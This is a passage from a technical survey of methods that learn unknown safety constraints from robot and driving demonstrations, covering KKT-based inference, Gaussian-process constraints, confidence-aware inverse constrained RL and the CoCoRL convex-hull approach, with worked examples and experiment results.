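Because the safe set was a box, a perfect match means that the demonstrations together reached every side of it. They did so partly because of the task. Without position limits, the most efficient joint movement would have swung the hand outward in a wide arc, so the optimizer pushed the hand up against the limits. Chou and colleagues also chose the demonstrations to be informative, so the result shows how few can be enough, and ordinary users may need many more.

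In the second test, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly around a known obstacle without turning too fast. Its state has 12 dimensions: position, orientation and the rates at which both change. The unknown constraint limited only the three angular velocities, so the learner had to find six numbers. Two demonstrations of 25 steps were enough to recover both sets exactly, again without errors. Sampling took 8.5 minutes and solving took 12 seconds. The dimension of the machine's state matters less than the dimension of the constraint, although complicated dynamics make it harder to sample trajectories with a lower objective value.

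For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network on the same trajectories to classify states as safe or unsafe. It was less accurate than the integer program on both the arm and the quadrotor, even though they scored it only on states the integer program could classify. On the arm, its accuracy sometimes fell as they added demonstrations. Training produces one constraint that roughly fits the demonstrations, whereas the integer program classifies a state only when all the constraints that fit exactly agree on it.

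The sampling method can use a simulator instead of equations of motion. In a third test, a robot arm pushed a block around an unknown rectangular area, and only the simulator could predict how the block would slide. Two demonstrations again gave error-free results, but sampling took two hours for each. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, also simulates random inputs and keeps those that have a lower cost than the demonstration. It then solves for a single set of constraint parameters that fits the data. The containment proof does not cover this solution, because other parameters that fit equally well may disagree with it.

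### Learning from what blocks an improvement

In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) eliminate sampling. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no nearby safe trajectory has a lower cost. Constraints must therefore block every small change that would lower the cost, and the KKT conditions describe those constraints.

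For a trajectory ξ with cost c and constraints gᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0, each constraint has a multiplier λᵢ, which measures how strongly it holds the trajectory back. The conditions are:

- gᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0, so the trajectory obeys every constraint
- λᵢ ≥ 0, so a constraint can push only towards its safe side
- λᵢ gᵢ(ξ) = 0, so only a constraint that the trajectory touches can push at all
- ∇c(ξ) + Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(ξ) = 0, so the pushes exactly cancel the pull of the cost

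Equations of motion enter the last condition in the same way, except that their multipliers can have either sign.

The point robot's stop at (x, y) has cost 2 + 2x² + 2y². At (0, 1), the gradient of this cost is (0, 4), so the cost falls fastest straight downward. The stop touches no known constraint, so the top edge of an obstacle must be keeping it from moving lower. If that edge is at height b, the constraint is b − y ≤ 0, and its gradient is (0, −1). The last condition gives 4 − λ = 0, so λ = 4. The third condition then gives 4(b − 1) = 0, so b = 1. The learner finds the edge's exact height without generating any unsafe trajectories. If there is only one box, everything above that height is guaranteed safe. The box could still be as thin as a line, because local optimality only compares the demonstration with nearby trajectories, not with bigger detours.

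In the full problem, the unknowns are θ and all the multipliers. The third condition requires either the multiplier or the distance to the constraint to be zero, which can be encoded with a variable that is 0 or 1. More such variables record which side of each box a state is on. If θ only shifts the sides of the boxes, the conditions become a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns are whole numbers and all relations are linear. The safety query and volume extraction work as before.

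If θ also changes the direction of an edge, the last condition contains products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. Chou and colleagues replace each product with a new variable that need not equal it. The program can then no longer recover θ, but the queries are still reliable because the replacement only adds candidates to F. This may shrink the guaranteed sets but cannot make them wrong.

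The containment proof carries over with almost no change. A locally optimal demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions for the true θ*, so θ* is consistent, and whenever all consistent parameters classify a point the same way, that classification is correct. If the demonstrations are only approximately optimal, the method searches for the parameters under which they violate the KKT conditions least. This loses the guarantee, because nobody knows in general how excess cost translates into violations of those conditions.

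This version needs differentiable equations of motion, so a simulator is not enough. Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the equations with a learned, differentiable model, which lets them recover constraints when the dynamics are unknown. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the same conditions to robots that work together. Each robot has a filter that corrects its intended action if that action would be unsafe. An observer that knows both the intended and the corrected action can solve the filter's KKT conditions to find the constraint that caused the correction.

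### When the cost is uncertain

The learner may not know exactly what the demonstrator was minimizing. The 2020 method can also treat the weights in the cost as unknown if the cost is linear in them. A state is then guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every combination of constraint and weights consistent with the demonstrations.

The learner can sometimes guarantee more when the cost has more unknown weights. Chou and colleagues tested this with two demonstrations that fully reveal a rectangular obstacle when the cost is known. With two unknown weights, each between −5 and 5, on the squared horizontal and vertical lengths of the steps, the learner could no longer guarantee that any area was safe or unsafe. With 20 unknown weights, each between 0.001 and 5, on even powers of the step lengths from the 2nd to the 20th, it recovered the obstacle and the safe set completely.

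If both weights can be −1, the demonstrator may have wanted the longest possible path, which would explain the detour without any obstacle. The 20 positive weights all penalize movement, so only an obstacle can explain the detour.

Zero weights would be as harmful as negative ones. If every weight is zero, all trajectories have the same objective value, and any demonstration is optimal under any constraint it obeys. The lower limit of 0.001 on the weights is therefore essential. An engineer can use this method without knowing the demonstrator's exact preferences, but must be sure that the demonstrator cared at least a little about effort.

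### A robot bartender

The most realistic experiment used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that serves drinks. The arm must not spill the drinks, hit the bar top or the cabinet, or make sweeping movements close to the customer, who might find them aggressive. The learner had to find 15 numbers: three for the bar top, two for the cabinet, six for the tilt of the hand and four for the space around the customer. A person gave five demonstrations by moving a virtual arm with hand-held controllers.

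Solving took 17.2 seconds, and the guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe sets both matched the true ones. The theorem does not cover this result, because the human demonstrations were not exactly optimal. The program represented the arm by 18 points on its surface, so it did not check the parts of the arm between them.

The 2019 sampling method did much worse on the same demonstrations. It learned the tilt limits fairly well but did not identify the bar top or the cabinet as unsafe. Each sampled trajectory adds 18 points per time step, so the integer program could handle only a few trajectories.

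A harder version of the quadrotor task required the vehicle to avoid two buildings and obey limits on its tilt, turning rate and controls, with 23 unknown parameters in all. An optimizer generated six demonstrations. The learner was given only a range, 0.01 to 3, for each of the six weights in the cost function. It first assumed one building, found that no solution existed, and added a second. Solving took 19.4 seconds. The sampling method did about as well on some of the simpler limits, such as the turning rate, but it had trouble with the buildings even though it was given the exact cost function. The quadrotor cannot change course abruptly, so it is hard to find lower-cost trajectories that isolate a single unsafe state.

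A planner can use the learned constraint in two ways. It can extract boxes of guaranteed-safe space in advance and then check whether each state of a new trajectory lies in one of them. Chou and colleagues did this for the bartender and the quadrotor and found new safe trajectories for both. The planner can instead query the solver about each state during planning. A query about a single state took 16.4 seconds on average for the bartender, so checking 10,000 states would take almost two days.

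Queries are much faster when the constraint is simpler. In another experiment, the arm had to keep a heavy object away from glassware inside an elliptical cylinder. A query took 0.073 seconds on average, and the planner found two new trajectories in two and six minutes. If the guaranteed-safe set is too small to contain a path to the goal, the planner can still avoid the guaranteed-unsafe set, but its path may cross undecided states and so is not proven safe.

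## Planning when the guaranteed-safe set is too small

Suppose a drone has to fly over a box-shaped obstacle to cross a room 5 metres high. The demonstrators flew around the obstacle, which revealed its sides, but its height could be anything from 1 to 5 metres. Every height the drone could choose is undecided, because some constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. A planner that accepts only guaranteed-safe states finds no way across, even if the obstacle is only 1 metre high.

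Chou and colleagues argued in 2020 that the guaranteed-safe set is too small in most realistic settings. In a cluttered home, a robot arm could plan with certainty only if the demonstrations had pressed up against each of the many obstacles.

The alternative is to let the robot cross undecided states when they are probably safe. "Probably" needs a definition, since the obstacle has a fixed height and a given plan either clears it or does not. Methods published between 2020 and 2024 define it differently, and their probabilities are inaccurate under different conditions.

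### A belief over the consistent constraints

The 2020 method starts by computing F, the set of consistent parameters. In their earlier work with the KKT conditions, Chou and colleagues had only checked whether a state was safe for every parameter in F or unsafe for every one. If the unsafe set is a union of boxes with unknown sides, F is a union of boxes in parameter space. The solver finds the largest box of parameters that all satisfy the KKT conditions, removes it and repeats until nothing is left. Chou and colleagues prove that this ends after finitely many rounds and misses no consistent parameter. For the drone, F is the range of heights from 1 to 5 metres.

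The learner also needs a prior, which gives the probability of each constraint before any demonstration. Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal, and impossible under all others. Learning from the demonstrations then amounts to deleting the inconsistent constraints and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The result is called a belief. With a uniform prior,

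Pr(trajectory is safe) = volume of the parameters in F that allow the trajectory / volume of F

If the drone crosses at 4 metres, it is safe for obstacle heights from 1 to 4 metres. That is three quarters of the range, so the probability that the crossing is safe is 75%. To reach 90%, the drone must fly at 4.6 metres.

The assumption about the demonstrators discards some information. They may have flown around the obstacle because it was too tall to fly over, but their detour is locally optimal whether the obstacle is 1 metre high or 5. The uniform belief may therefore overstate the probability that the obstacle is low, and so understate the risk of flying over it.

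The planner searches for the lowest-cost trajectory whose probability of safety is at least some required value, a problem known as chance-constrained planning. Computing the probability exactly is hard when there are many parameters, so the planner chooses a few non-overlapping boxes inside F along with the trajectory, requires the trajectory to be safe for every parameter in them, and counts only their volume toward the required value. The trajectory may also be safe for parameters outside these boxes, so its probability of safety under the belief is at least the required value. However, the planner may miss a lower-cost trajectory. It can also search for the safest possible plan, or for the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety. When the equations are too complicated for this approach, Chou and colleagues plan against a random sample of consistent constraints and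 lose the guarantee.

The probability is only over the unknown parameters. "90% safe" means that the plan would succeed in 90% of the rooms that fit the demonstrations, if rooms occurred as often as the prior assumes. If the actual obstacle is a cupboard that reaches the ceiling, the drone will crash whatever probability the plan was given. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that makes a box more likely in proportion to its size, and the planned trajectories kept a greater distance. Under that prior, the drone's chance at 4 metres falls from 75% to 62.5% with the same demonstrations.

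### Replanning when the robot meets the constraint

A robot can also gather evidence as it moves. Each sensor reading removes more parameters from F, and the robot switches plans if the current one no longer looks good. It can prepare some of these contingency plans in advance.

Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain extent. The weight limited the quadrotor's squared control input to a maximum somewhere between 97.85 and 100. No plan could reach the goal within the allowed 30 time steps and satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. The safest plan satisfied 69.1% of them. If it failed, the first contingency plan satisfied 54.9% of those that remained.

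The quadrotor violated a constraint 0.54 times on average before it reached the goal. A planner that enforced randomly sampled constraints until no more would fit averaged 1.30 violations, and one that avoided little more than the guaranteed-unsafe states averaged 9.10. Chou and colleagues also predicted how often each number of violations should occur, and 500,000 simulated trials matched the prediction closely. But they drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed, so the match confirms the calculation but is not evidence for the prior.

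Even the safest first plan failed in about three cases out of ten. That may be acceptable if failure means a brief overload of the motors, but not if it means hitting a person.

A sensor that works at a distance can avoid much of this risk. In another experiment, a quadrotor flew through a maze using a laser scanner with a range of 2 metres. Five demonstrations had revealed that there were five obstacles but little about their size, which left 30 unknown parameters. The planner could send the quadrotor into undecided space only where it would sense each undecided state in time to brake. A wrong guess about an obstacle then causes a detour instead of a collision, provided that the simplified model of the quadrotor's motion is accurate enough.

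A guaranteed-safe plan did exist in this maze, but it required a control effort of 6.29. The new policy averaged 1.28. An optimistic planner that treated unseen space as free averaged 5.51, because it explored a likely dead end. The new policy's approach works for walls, which a laser can detect, but would not help with a rule against flying over a neighbour's garden.

The belief is also wrong if the true constraint does not have the assumed shape. In a third experiment, two demonstrations partly revealed a shelf, which the learner modelled as a single box. The learner detected the error only when the robot arm, while moving around the shelf, hit a second object that the model did not include. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the space the arm had already crossed and the collision, so the learner added a second box and found a new path. The arm's joints turned through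 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a planner that had neither the demonstrations nor the box model.

Contact readings are also slow to process. The arm's sensors detected that it had touched something but not exactly where, so the reading showed only that at least one of 300 points was unsafe. Updating the belief with this one reading took 30 minutes. Updating it with a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scan showed whether each point was safe or unsafe.

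### A constraint without an assumed shape

Approximating the outline of a tree takes many boxes, and the computation grows exponentially with their number. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) therefore uses the KKT conditions to extract information that does not depend on any assumed shape.

The method first looks for the points where a demonstration touches the unknown constraint. At each time step, a linear program checks whether the KKT conditions can hold without a contribution from that constraint. If they can't, the demonstration must be touching it, and the direction of the missing contribution shows which way the boundary faces. For the point robot's stop at (0, 1), this gives a horizontal boundary through that point. In other cases, such as a car braking just before it reaches an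 obstacle, several directions may be possible, so the method keeps only the points where the direction is unique.

The next step is to fit a function g that is positive at unsafe states and zero or negative at safe ones. At the points of contact, g must be zero and increase towards the obstacle. Many functions satisfy these conditions, so Chou and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. It gives a best estimate of g at each state and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

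A normal distribution has no upper limit, so even a state that a demonstrator visited has some probability of being unsafe. Training can make this probability small but not zero. The method therefore cannot guarantee that visited states are safe, whereas the grid and the boxes could.

The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the start. It adds a branch only if the whole path to its tip is safe with the required probability. Checking each state separately is not enough because, if the states are independent, a path of 20 states that each have a 99% chance of being safe has only an 82% chance of being safe overall. States close together are usually safe or unsafe together, which the joint normal distribution takes into account.

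The table shows how many states the method misclassified. In the "margin" columns, a state counts as safe only if g plus two standard deviations is at most zero. The last column is for the earlier KKT method, which used two to 20 boxes and here returned one well-fitting constraint rather than a guaranteed-safe set.

| Constraint | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, best estimate | Wrongly safe, with margin | Wrongly unsafe, with margin | Wrongly safe, boxes |
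|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0.000% | 3.5% | 22.6% |
| Hills (car) | 9 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 64.8% | 5.9% |
| Two boxes (quadrotor) | 24 | 3.2% | 0.19% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Tree (quadrotor) | 25 | 0.6% | 0.004% | 31.4% | 14.9% |
| Obstacle for an arm | 50 | 1.4% | 0.01% | 70.6% | 17.2% |

The margin removes nearly all the dangerous errors, but in three of the five tasks it also marks most safe space as unsafe. Chou and colleagues consider this caution useful because it keeps plans near the demonstrations and away from obstacles that nobody has touched, but they acknowledge that it may restrict the robot needlessly. Correct prior knowledge helped in the two-box row, where the learner was told that the obstacle consisted of two boxes and made no errors.

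The method calculates the probability of safety over functions drawn from a Gaussian process, so the stated safety level is correct only if the true constraint is such a draw. The model in these experiments favours smooth functions, so it produced ripples around the sharp edges of the boxes. A thin post between two demonstrated paths would be a more serious problem, because a smooth model makes such a post improbable and could assign a high probability of safety to a plan that hits it. The contact points can also be wrong, because the method assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. If a demonstrator leaves a wide gap for comfort, the method would infer contact with an obstacle that is actually further away.

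The planning experiments provide little evidence about whether the probabilities are accurate. Chou and colleagues required 90% safety and report five plans for the car and six around the tree, all of which obeyed the true constraint. Even if the real rate were 80%, eleven independent plans would all succeed about 9% of the time, and these plans relied on only two learned constraints.

In later work, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) keep the Gaussian process but use its uncertainty to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration (*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*). Zhang and colleagues use neural networks instead, noting that Gaussian processes scale poorly as the data grow.

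### A confidence level chosen by the user

Most methods for inverse constrained reinforcement learning return a single best estimate of the constraint, which may be looser than the true one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu et al., 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level, such as 90%. The method is meant to return a constraint at least as tight as the true one with that probability.

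In their lane-change example, φ is the fraction of people who would judge a particular manoeuvre safe. The learner does not know φ, so a neural network compares the manoeuvre with every demonstration and adds up the evidence that it is safe and, separately, the evidence that it is not. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown fraction. At 90% confidence, the learner replaces φ with the value that φ has a 90% chance of exceeding.

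If the totals are 8 for and 0 against, this value is 0.77 at 90% confidence and 0.93 at 50% confidence, so requiring more confidence makes the constraint tighter. With 80 for and 0 against, the value at 90% confidence rises to 0.97, so more demonstrations can loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

Training alternates between two steps. In a simulator, the agent learns a policy that maximizes the known reward under the current constraint. The learner then adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable.

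The same procedure indicates when there are too few demonstrations. The user also sets a target reward, and if the policy falls short of it, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. In a simulated walking task, Subramanian and colleagues raised the target from 1,000 to 2,000 and found that the learner needed more demonstrations to reach it. Liu and colleagues describe this check as a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. However, a policy can also fall short because the true constraint makes the target unreachable or because the agent trained badly, and more demonstrations will not fix either problem.

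Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks based on recorded German traffic. At a 70% confidence level, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke the true constraint for four of the five robots. The exception was a cart that balances a pole and earns more reward on the forbidden side. In the walking task, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% led to fewer violations and lower rewards.

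These experiments measured how often the resulting policy broke the true constraint, which does not directly test the stated confidence level. A confidence level of 70% is supposed to be the probability that the learned constraint is tight enough, and this can differ widely from how often the policy breaks the true constraint. For example, if a learned speed limit is slightly too high, a policy that always drives at that limit breaks the law on every trip. A car too slow to exceed the true limit never breaks the law, even if the learned limit is far too high.

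Here the probability comes from the network's Beta distribution, and no theorem connects it to the true constraint. The training objective uses only one value from that distribution, the one that replaces φ. Many distributions share this value, so a good fit does not show that the spread reflects the learner's real uncertainty. A network that generalizes badly could assign strong evidence to a manoeuvre unlike any in the demonstrations.

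Subramanian and colleagues checked the network's probabilities against 500 trajectories whose safety they knew. The probabilities were more accurate than those of an earlier method for four of the robots and about equally accurate for the cart. In practice, a user could not run this check because it requires knowing the true constraint. The researchers state that the method assumes infallible experts and cannot guarantee that its policy will respect the true constraint.

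Zhang and colleagues note that this method and the uncertainty-aware approach that Xu and Liu published in 2024 still learn by trial and error, like most inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also treats the safety of undemonstrated states as probabilistic. It trains the agent's estimates of how promising each action is, so that demonstrated actions score high and actions in undemonstrated states score lower on average. The agent should then prefer familiar behaviour and, if it ends up in a probably unsafe state, look for actions likely to lead back to safety. Because scores are lower only on average, a particular unsafe action may still score higher than a safe one.

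## A driving simulator: the convex hull of safe policies

The grid and box methods rely on the learner knowing what the demonstrators wanted, at least up to a few weights. Someone watching drivers at a crossroads doesn't know this. One driver turns left in a hurry, another prefers to go slowly and turns right, and the observer knows only that both obey the same rules. Lindner and colleagues developed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) for this situation. It uses neither the demonstrators' rewards nor the equations of motion, and its proof of safety requires only safe demonstrators and a suitable list of features to measure. Many later methods still need the rewards, including the one in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*.

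### Describing a policy by its totals

CoCoRL learns the budgets of a CMDP, so each demonstration is a whole policy. The designer chooses features that take a value between 0 and 1 at every step. In traffic, one feature could be 1 whenever the car is speeding and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 whenever it is too close to the car in front. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals

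f(π) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

If γ is 0.9, a car that speeds at every step has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a total of 4 means speeding for 40% of the discounted time. With two features, each policy is a point in the plane.

Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The expected total cost is then the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, so each budget has the form w · f(π) ≤ ξ. The learner is not given the weights w, the threshold ξ or the number of budgets.

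### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Suppose two drivers are safe, and a third tosses a coin before each trip to decide which of them to copy. The third driver's expected totals and expected costs are halfway between those of the other two. If the first two drivers' expected costs are both within a budget, the third driver's must be too.

The same is true of any weighted average of any number of safe policies. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a policy's feature expectations equal an average of the demonstrations with weights λ₁, …, λₖ, which are not negative and add up to one, then

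w · f(π) = λ₁ w · f(π₁) + … + λₖ w · f(πₖ) ≤ λ₁ξ + … + λₖξ = ξ

This holds for every w and ξ that the demonstrators respected, so the learner doesn't have to know them. Only the new policy's totals matter, so it doesn't have to randomize or resemble any demonstrator. The demonstrators need not have driven well, but a single unsafe one can bring unsafe policies into the hull.

Averaging positions would be a mistake. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their average position is at the tree. A driver who tosses a coin to choose which of them to follow passes the tree on one side or the other.

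### A safe policy outside the hull

Suppose the true limits are 4 for speeding and 4 for tailgating, and three demonstrators have totals of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their hull is a triangle. The point (2, 2) is halfway between the second and third demonstrators, so it is guaranteed safe.

A policy at (3, 3) obeys both limits but lies outside the triangle. The three demonstrators would also have been safe under a single rule that speeding and tailgating together may not exceed 4, which (3, 3) breaks with a total of 6. Because the demonstrations fit either set of rules, they don't guarantee that (3, 3) is safe. A fourth demonstrator with totals of (4, 4) would rule out the combined rule. The hull would then grow to the full square, raising coverage of the safe set from 50% to 100%, and (3, 3) would be guaranteed safe.

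| Speeding, tailgating | Truly safe? | Three demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | guaranteed safe | guaranteed safe |
| (3, 3) | yes | undecided | guaranteed safe |
| (5, 2) | no | undecided | undecided |
| (5, 5) | no | undecided | guaranteed unsafe if the demonstrators were optimal |

Lindner and colleagues prove that this refusal is unavoidable. The budgets that allow exactly the hull fit all the demonstrations and rule out every policy outside it, so no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The hull is therefore the guaranteed-safe set in the sense of the earlier sections. It is the smallest convex set around the demonstrated totals, just as the guaranteed-safe set was the smallest box around the visited states when the safe set was a box.

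Further assumptions can enlarge the set of policies guaranteed to be safe. If the only demonstrations came from the drivers at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull would be the line between them. A more careful driver at (1, 1) would be outside the hull, because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. Some rules do set a minimum, such as a minimum speed on a motorway. A designer who knows that speeding and tailgating can only do harm could safely add every policy with lower totals of both than a guaranteed-safe one.

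The last row of the table relies on a separate result about unsafe policies. It assumes that each demonstrator chose the best safe policy for some reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and that this reward is not the same for all the demonstrations. The driver at (4, 4) earned at least as much reward there as at (4, 0) or (0, 4), so neither speeding nor tailgating can have a negative weight, and at least one weight must be positive. Totals of (5, 5) would have earned this driver more, so they must be unsafe. Totals of (5, 2) remain undecided, because a driver who gains only from tailgating would prefer (4, 4) even if (5, 2) were safe.

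### From the hull to a new policy

A convex hull of finitely many points has flat faces, and each face corresponds to a linear inequality. The triangle in the example has three:

- speeding ≥ 0
- tailgating ≥ 0
- speeding + tailgating ≤ 4

CoCoRL turns each inequality into a cost function and a threshold. Together with the new task's reward, these form an inferred CMDP, which any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can try to solve. Its solution is the best policy in the hull. The inferred budgets need not match the true ones in number or meaning. For example, an inferred budget may limit speeding and tailgating jointly, even though no true budget does.

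Many demonstrations can produce a hull with thousands of tiny faces. The program therefore starts from one demonstration and repeatedly adds the one furthest from the current hull, until the rest are all close to it. Leaving out demonstrations can only shrink the hull, so the guarantee still holds. If all the demonstrations lie in a plane within a higher-dimensional space, the hull is flat and an optimizer would almost never land exactly on it, so the program accepts policies within a small tolerance of the plane. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because the proof does not cover the tolerance.

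The learning algorithm finds its policy by trial and error, so CoCoRL does not need equations of motion. But many of the policies the algorithm tries will be outside the hull, so it needs a simulator or some other place where mistakes are harmless.

### Why inferring a reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning can fail even in a world with one state and two actions.

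Their example can be retold with a dispatcher who sends each lorry through one of two villages. Neither village may receive more than half of the lorries on average. The dispatcher keeps no record of earlier lorries, so the only safe policy is to toss a fair coin each time. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes this policy optimal. Both routes must earn the same reward, or the dispatcher would do better by always choosing the one with the higher reward. But then sending every lorry through the first village is also optimal, even though it is unsafe.

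The reason is that an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whatever its reward, whereas in some CMDPs every safe policy is random.

A penalty shared by several demonstrators can also fail to explain their behavior, even if the learner knows their rewards. Suppose one dispatcher earns the same on both routes and another earns 1 more on the route through the second village. Both must choose their route by coin toss to stay safe. The penalty must be equal for the two villages to explain the first dispatcher's behavior, but 1 higher for the second village to explain the other's.

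*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) nevertheless argues for the simpler technique. Methods that learn a cost function usually also adjust a multiplier that sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. If the learner can scale the cost function freely, the function can absorb the multiplier, and the two learning problems become equivalent. On five simulated robots, the paper's improved version of the simpler technique earned more reward before the first violation than a standard constrained method and generally violated the constraints less often, though results varied widely between runs.

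This does not contradict the result about the dispatcher. Hugessen and colleagues assume the rewards are known, and for a new task they recommend using the learned function as a constraint with a new multiplier. They neither claim that keeping the old penalty is safe nor prove that the learned constraint lies inside the true one.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the case where the penalty does stay the same. Their bound on the number of samples needed is lower for learning penalties than for learning constraints, by a factor of about 100 when γ is 0.9. They then moved the learned penalties and constraints to four altered grid worlds, where the goal was worth between 2 and 15 instead of 1 and random moves were twice as common. The agents with penalties entered forbidden cells, while those with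 constraints learned to avoid them.

Those were hard constraints. Yue and colleagues note that with budgets, a transferred cost function no longer guarantees safety either, although it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a penalty is. The hull avoids this problem because it limits the totals directly. As long as the features and the true budgets stay the same, totals inside the hull are safe in any environment and for any reward.

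### Estimating the totals from recorded trips

The proof assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact totals. In practice, it has to estimate them by averaging over recorded trips. If a driver's true speeding total is 4 but the recorded trips average 4.3, the hull extends to 4.3, and a policy at that point exceeds the limit by 0.3.

Lindner and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case, called ε-safety. With enough trips from each demonstrator, there is a high probability that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any budget by more than ε. The user chooses ε and the probability. Halving ε takes about four times as many trips, while the number needed from each demonstrator grows only slowly as demonstrators are added. The theorem covers errors in the demonstrators' totals. The new policy's totals must also be estimated from trial runs, and errors in those estimates add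 to the excess.

A stricter method uses a guaranteed hull, which contains only the policies that would be in the hull wherever the true totals lie within their margins of error. Suppose there is one feature, and two demonstrators have estimated totals of 1 and 4, each accurate to within 0.5. Every possible hull contains the range from 1.5 to 3.5, so that range is the guaranteed hull. If the margins are right, no policy in it exceeds the budget.

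With margins of 2 instead of 0.5, the two true totals could be equal at several different values, so no policy is in every possible hull and the guaranteed hull is empty. Finding the guaranteed hull also takes much more computation, because the program must intersect many hulls, and the computation grows quickly with the number of features.

Margins are likely to be wide with human drivers, because each driver may contribute only one recorded trip. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a safety guarantee then needs another assumption, for example that every recorded trip stayed within the budgets.

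### Safe on average

CoCoRL's guarantee, like the CMDP budgets, covers expected totals, not every trip. The driver who tosses a coin has expected totals of (2, 2), and each trip has totals of (4, 0) or (0, 4), so no trip exceeds a limit if the two demonstrators never did. A driver who behaves perfectly on four trips out of five, then speeds and tailgates throughout the fifth for totals of (10, 10), also has expected totals of (2, 2). The hull therefore contains both policies.

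*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) studies the stricter requirement that damage stay within a budget on every run. In its example, each move left earns the agent reward and causes one unit of damage, and a move right ends the run. An agent that goes left with 80% probability at each step suffers 4 units of damage on average, but more than 4 in about a third of runs. To stay within 4 units every time, the agent has to keep count of the damage and stop at the limit. CoCoRL's features don't include this count unless the designer adds it.

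The average is enough when it is zero. If no demonstrator ever leaves the road, policies in the hull practically never do either.

Without discounting, an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per trip also keeps the share of unsafe trips at or below 1%, as in any CMDP. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the correction for discounted totals, which can be large on long trips. With γ at 0.9, an unsafe step 50 steps into a trip counts about 1/200 as much as one at the start, so the limit has to be about 200 times stricter to guarantee the same 1%. Even a policy with very few unsafe trips can exceed the limit on the average if those trips contain many unsafe steps.

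### Choosing the features

The proof also fails if the true costs are not weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose the only feature is a car's position across the road, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and there is a tree in the middle. One demonstrator drives along the left edge and another along the right. A car that drives straight at the tree has a feature total halfway between theirs, so CoCoRL would classify it as safe. The true cost is high in the middle and zero at both edges, which no weighted sum of positions can match.

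In a world with finitely many states and actions, a designer can avoid this by using one feature for each state-action pair, equal to the discounted time a policy spends on it. Every possible cost is then a weighted sum of the features. But if no demonstrator entered a state, the features for that state are zero throughout the hull, so no policy in the hull can enter it. The grid method had the same restriction, since it guaranteed safety only for visited cells.

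### Grid worlds

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL with such features on 10-by-10 grids. Each grid had 20 goal cells that gave a reward and 10 "limited" cells. Four budgets restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. They generated 100 random versions of each experiment and solved them exactly by linear programming, so the optimizer could not be the cause of a poor result.

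They compared CoCoRL with three forms of inverse reinforcement learning. One inferred a separate reward from each demonstration and added the average to the new task's reward. Another inferred individual rewards together with a shared penalty. The third received the demonstrators' true rewards and inferred only the shared penalty. A fourth baseline, idealized imitation, stored the demonstrated policies and chose whichever earned the most reward on the new task.

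CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the highest a safe policy could achieve. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods was reliably safe, even the one given the rewards.

Imitation did exactly as well as CoCoRL when the world stayed the same, whether or not the goals moved. This is because every reward with these features is a weighted sum of their totals, which always reaches its maximum over the convex hull at a corner. Each corner is a demonstration, so in an unchanged world CoCoRL cannot earn more than the best demonstrated policy.

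The hull's advantage appeared when the environment changed. In the third experiment, the demonstrators' world replaced 20% of intended moves with random ones, while the test world had no random moves. In the test world, the stored policies visited different cells and exceeded the budgets. CoCoRL computed a new policy for the test world under the budgets it had already inferred and stayed safe.

### The intersection

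The larger test used highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator. The car approaches a four-way intersection among other traffic and can speed up, slow down, turn left or right, or go straight. Driving counts as safe if it stays within four budgets: the car may exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another vehicle in at most 20%, be off the road in at most 10%, and be in a collision in at most 5%. The guarantee refers to these limits, so a policy that sometimes crashes can count as safe.

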